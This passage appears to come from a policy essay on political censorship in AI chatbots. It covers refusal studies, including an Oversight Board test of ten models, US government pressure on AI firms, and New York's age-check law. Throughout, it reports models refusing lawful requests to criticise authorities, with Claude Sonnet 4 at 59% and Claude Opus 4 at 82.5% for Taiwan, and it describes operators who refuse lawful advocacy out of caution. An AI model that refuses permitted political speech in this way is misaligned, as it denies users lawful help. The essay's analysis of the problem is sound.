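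Counting only refusals can miss some of the restriction. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23 percent of the Chinese models' answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English.

The evidence that Chinese models are more restrictive is strong for requests about China but weaker for politics in general. In a separate test of harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 points larger for political requests than for others. With only eight models, a difference that large could easily be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

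Models from other countries also show signs of political restriction. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer when asked in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals may be harmless, since a model may decline when it doesn't recognise a name.

### The Oversight Board's test

The American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China even though no American law required them to, so a model can restrict political speech without a mandate from its own government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) examined this problem across more countries. The Board is a group of experts that rules on Meta's content decisions. A trust funded by Meta pays for it, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

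In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

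The Board used seven prompts for each target and repeated each prompt five times. Two asked for political criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the target, and two asked for material justifying or satirising violence. The researchers sent every prompt in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters. They obtained 13,524 answers.

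*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) found that models refused 34 percent of requests to criticize authorities in restrictive countries, compared with 14 percent for other countries. The rate for China was 45 percent. Refusal rates for the other prompts did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. Models refused 41 percent of requests for opinions in both groups, and more than 90 percent of requests involving violence.

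Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of requests for criticism in the restrictive countries and 16 percent in the others. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group, so this kind of refusal is avoidable.

The Board could not determine the cause, because it saw only the answers. Three explanations are possible, and they may all be partly true:

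- **Law.** A company may restrict criticism to satisfy a government or avoid liability. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to make a flyer about the king. But models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.
- **Training data.** A model may learn caution from text written under censorship or about its dangers. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. A government that controls the media can therefore influence a foreign model without regulating its developer.
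- **Company choice.** A developer may train its model to avoid political advocacy or to protect users from danger. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for the other countries.

Taiwan does not fit the explanation based on law. Its laws protect political criticism, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The model may treat subjects connected with China as sensitive wherever they arise.

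The cause of the refusals makes little immediate difference to people who want to protest in Brisbane against events in China, but it matters more to legislators. If the refusals come from censored training data, repealing a mandate would not remove them, and they could also occur in a country with no mandate.

### Political pressure in the United States

In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. It directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape answers. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

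A company can refuse the order's terms and sell to other customers, so the order is not an output mandate. A government may also reasonably want neutral tools for its staff. But companies often sell the same model to agencies and the public, so a change made for agencies may also reach the public. Neutrality is also hard to define, and the order's choice of example is political.

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, went further that month by demanding information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots, asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, put Trump last. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. Bailey suggested that the companies might have broken state consumer protection law by giving deceptive answers. A ranking of presidents is a political judgment, which consumer law is poorly suited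 to correct.

A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed applying a similar theory nationally. The FTC (2026) said that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorted a model's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that this could include training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. The Chinese standard treats such answers as a risk that developers must limit, so the same safeguard could help a company comply with that standard and expose it to FTC action.

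The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that steering a model to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI law, may still deceive consumers. A company may be able to avoid the problem by describing the model's aims truthfully. That makes the proposal less restrictive than a ban on particular opinions, but the FTC would still have to decide which answers are distorted.

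Groups that often disagree about regulation opposed the FTC's proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, warned against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government making itself the "arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026). Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board measured actual refusals.

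### Pressure to remove constraints

Governments can also press companies to remove limits. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department held that the law should determine how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

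In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

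The dispute concerned limits on how a customer may use a model, which overlap with output constraints but are not the same. It supports the fear that officials will use their power over AI companies for political ends. Supporters of mandates can also cite it, because Anthropic's restrictions were its own policy and the department could try to negotiate their removal. If Congress had written them into law, no agency could have demanded their removal as a condition of doing business.

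None of these American cases began with an output mandate, so rejecting mandates would not prevent political pressure. A mandate could still make the pressure more effective, because a company can ignore a letter about a ranking of presidents more easily than a possible $25,000 penalty for every forbidden answer.

### Adults who receive the minors' version

New York's law could affect political conversations between chatbots and adults, though it does not mention politics. An adult who has not passed an age check can ask for the arguments for and against a tax, but the chatbot may not say which side it finds more convincing. This is a small loss for many people, and some may prefer a chatbot that withholds its opinion.

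The ban on endorsing or promoting suicide or unlawful drug use could matter more. A cautious operator might refuse to write a speech in favour of assisted dying, or an essay arguing that a state should legalise psychedelic drugs. A court would probably allow both, because arguing for a change in the law is different from encouraging someone to die or take drugs. But refusing is still safer for the operator, which risks a penalty for producing banned output but not for refusing a lawful request.

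Suppose a chatbot has 5 million adult users and 500,000 users under 18 in New York. If a fifth of the adults decline the age check, a million adults would get the restricted version, twice the number of minors the law is meant to protect. The actual share of adults who would decline is unknown because the law is not yet in force.

Some adults will decline age checks because they don't want to identify themselves to a service they ask about their health, sexuality or politics. The bill text from the New York State Senate gives them only partial protection. It requires at least one method of age assurance that either does not use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. An operator could therefore comply by offering a face scan and an identity check, neither of them anonymous.

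The requirement to immediately delete age information reduces the danger. In 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had handled for age appeals. An operator that deletes such photos immediately has far fewer for hackers to steal. But the requirement does not help people who stay away because they doubt that the operator will delete their information.

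### How other speech laws have stayed contained

Supporters of mandates reply that democracies have restricted some kinds of speech for decades, most clearly child sexual abuse material, without going on to ban political opinions. Legislators can define the banned material narrowly, and a regulator that does not answer to politicians has less reason to protect them from criticism. Courts can also reject an extension, as the US Supreme Court did when it refused to extend the ban on child sexual abuse material to images involving no real child.

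British website blocking is a more mixed precedent. In 2004, BT, a telecoms company, introduced Cleanfeed to block child sexual abuse images. In 2011, a court ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. Courts later ordered internet providers to block websites selling counterfeit goods. Blocking did spread once the technology existed, but it spread to other unlawful material through public court orders, which is very different from letting a minister block a newspaper.

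These protections work less well when companies give in without challenging the government. If a company quietly makes its chatbot refuse political questions, a court has nothing to review, and users may never learn why the chatbot refuses. Some of the officials involved are also not independent of politics. The attorneys general of New York and Missouri are elected. The FTC has five seats, but only two commissioners voted on the proposal about ideological outputs, after Trump had removed the agency's two Democrats in 2025.

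### Design features that limit the spread

The wording of a mandate can make political use easier or harder.

| Feature | China's standard | EU ban on sexual images | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | No, four of the five groups have a catch-all | Yes, two kinds of material | Partly, one entry allows additions |
| Who can extend it | Regulators and other authorities, by issuing new rules | EU legislators | The attorney general, by regulation |
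| Limit on false refusals | Recommended maximum of 5% | None | None |
| Published tests | Method published, companies' questions and results generally not | No standard test | No standard test |

A closed list is probably the most important of these. A law with such a list can still grow, as the AI Act did when the EU added the ban on sexual images to its prohibitions, but legislators had to propose, debate and vote on that addition in public.

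New York's attorney general can add features to the law's list without a new vote by legislators. Additions can be features that simulate companionship or any design feature that is "deceptive as to minors", which the law defines to include outputs with a "capacity or tendency to deceive" even "credulous and unthinking minors". In Missouri, Bailey argued that chatbots' political answers might be deceptive. An official who shared that view and had New York's power could try to add misleading political answers to the list. A court would probably reject such a rule, since the law is about companion features and political answers have strong constitutional protection. Legislators could remove the doubt by limiting additions to features that simulate a relationship, or by requiring a vote on each one.

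Penalties for false refusals would give companies a reason not to block lawful speech just to be safe. But a limit on the overall refusal rate, such as China's 5 percent limit, would not protect political speech by itself. Suppose 1 percent of the test questions ask for help with lawful political organising. A model could refuse 86 percent of those, the rate that Liu and colleagues found for requests about China, and add less than one percentage point to its overall refusal rate, so it could easily stay under the limit. To protect political speech, the limit would have to apply to each subject separately.

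If a state could fine companies for refusing political questions, it could punish a company whose chatbot declines to rank presidents. Legislators could avoid this by penalising unequal treatment instead. A company could then refuse to write any campaign speeches, but it could not write them for some parties and refuse others.

Published tests would help outsiders detect that kind of inequality. A company could apply Liu and colleagues' method to its own model, changing only the country, party or politician in each request, and publish the questions and refusal rates. If the model refused 40 of 100 requests to criticise one party and 5 of 100 to criticise its rival, the company would have to explain the difference. An independent tester should keep some of the questions secret until after the test so that companies cannot train for them.

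The Oversight Board also wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or official pressure has led to a refusal. Outside testers can measure a refusal, but they need these disclosures to find out whether a government caused it.
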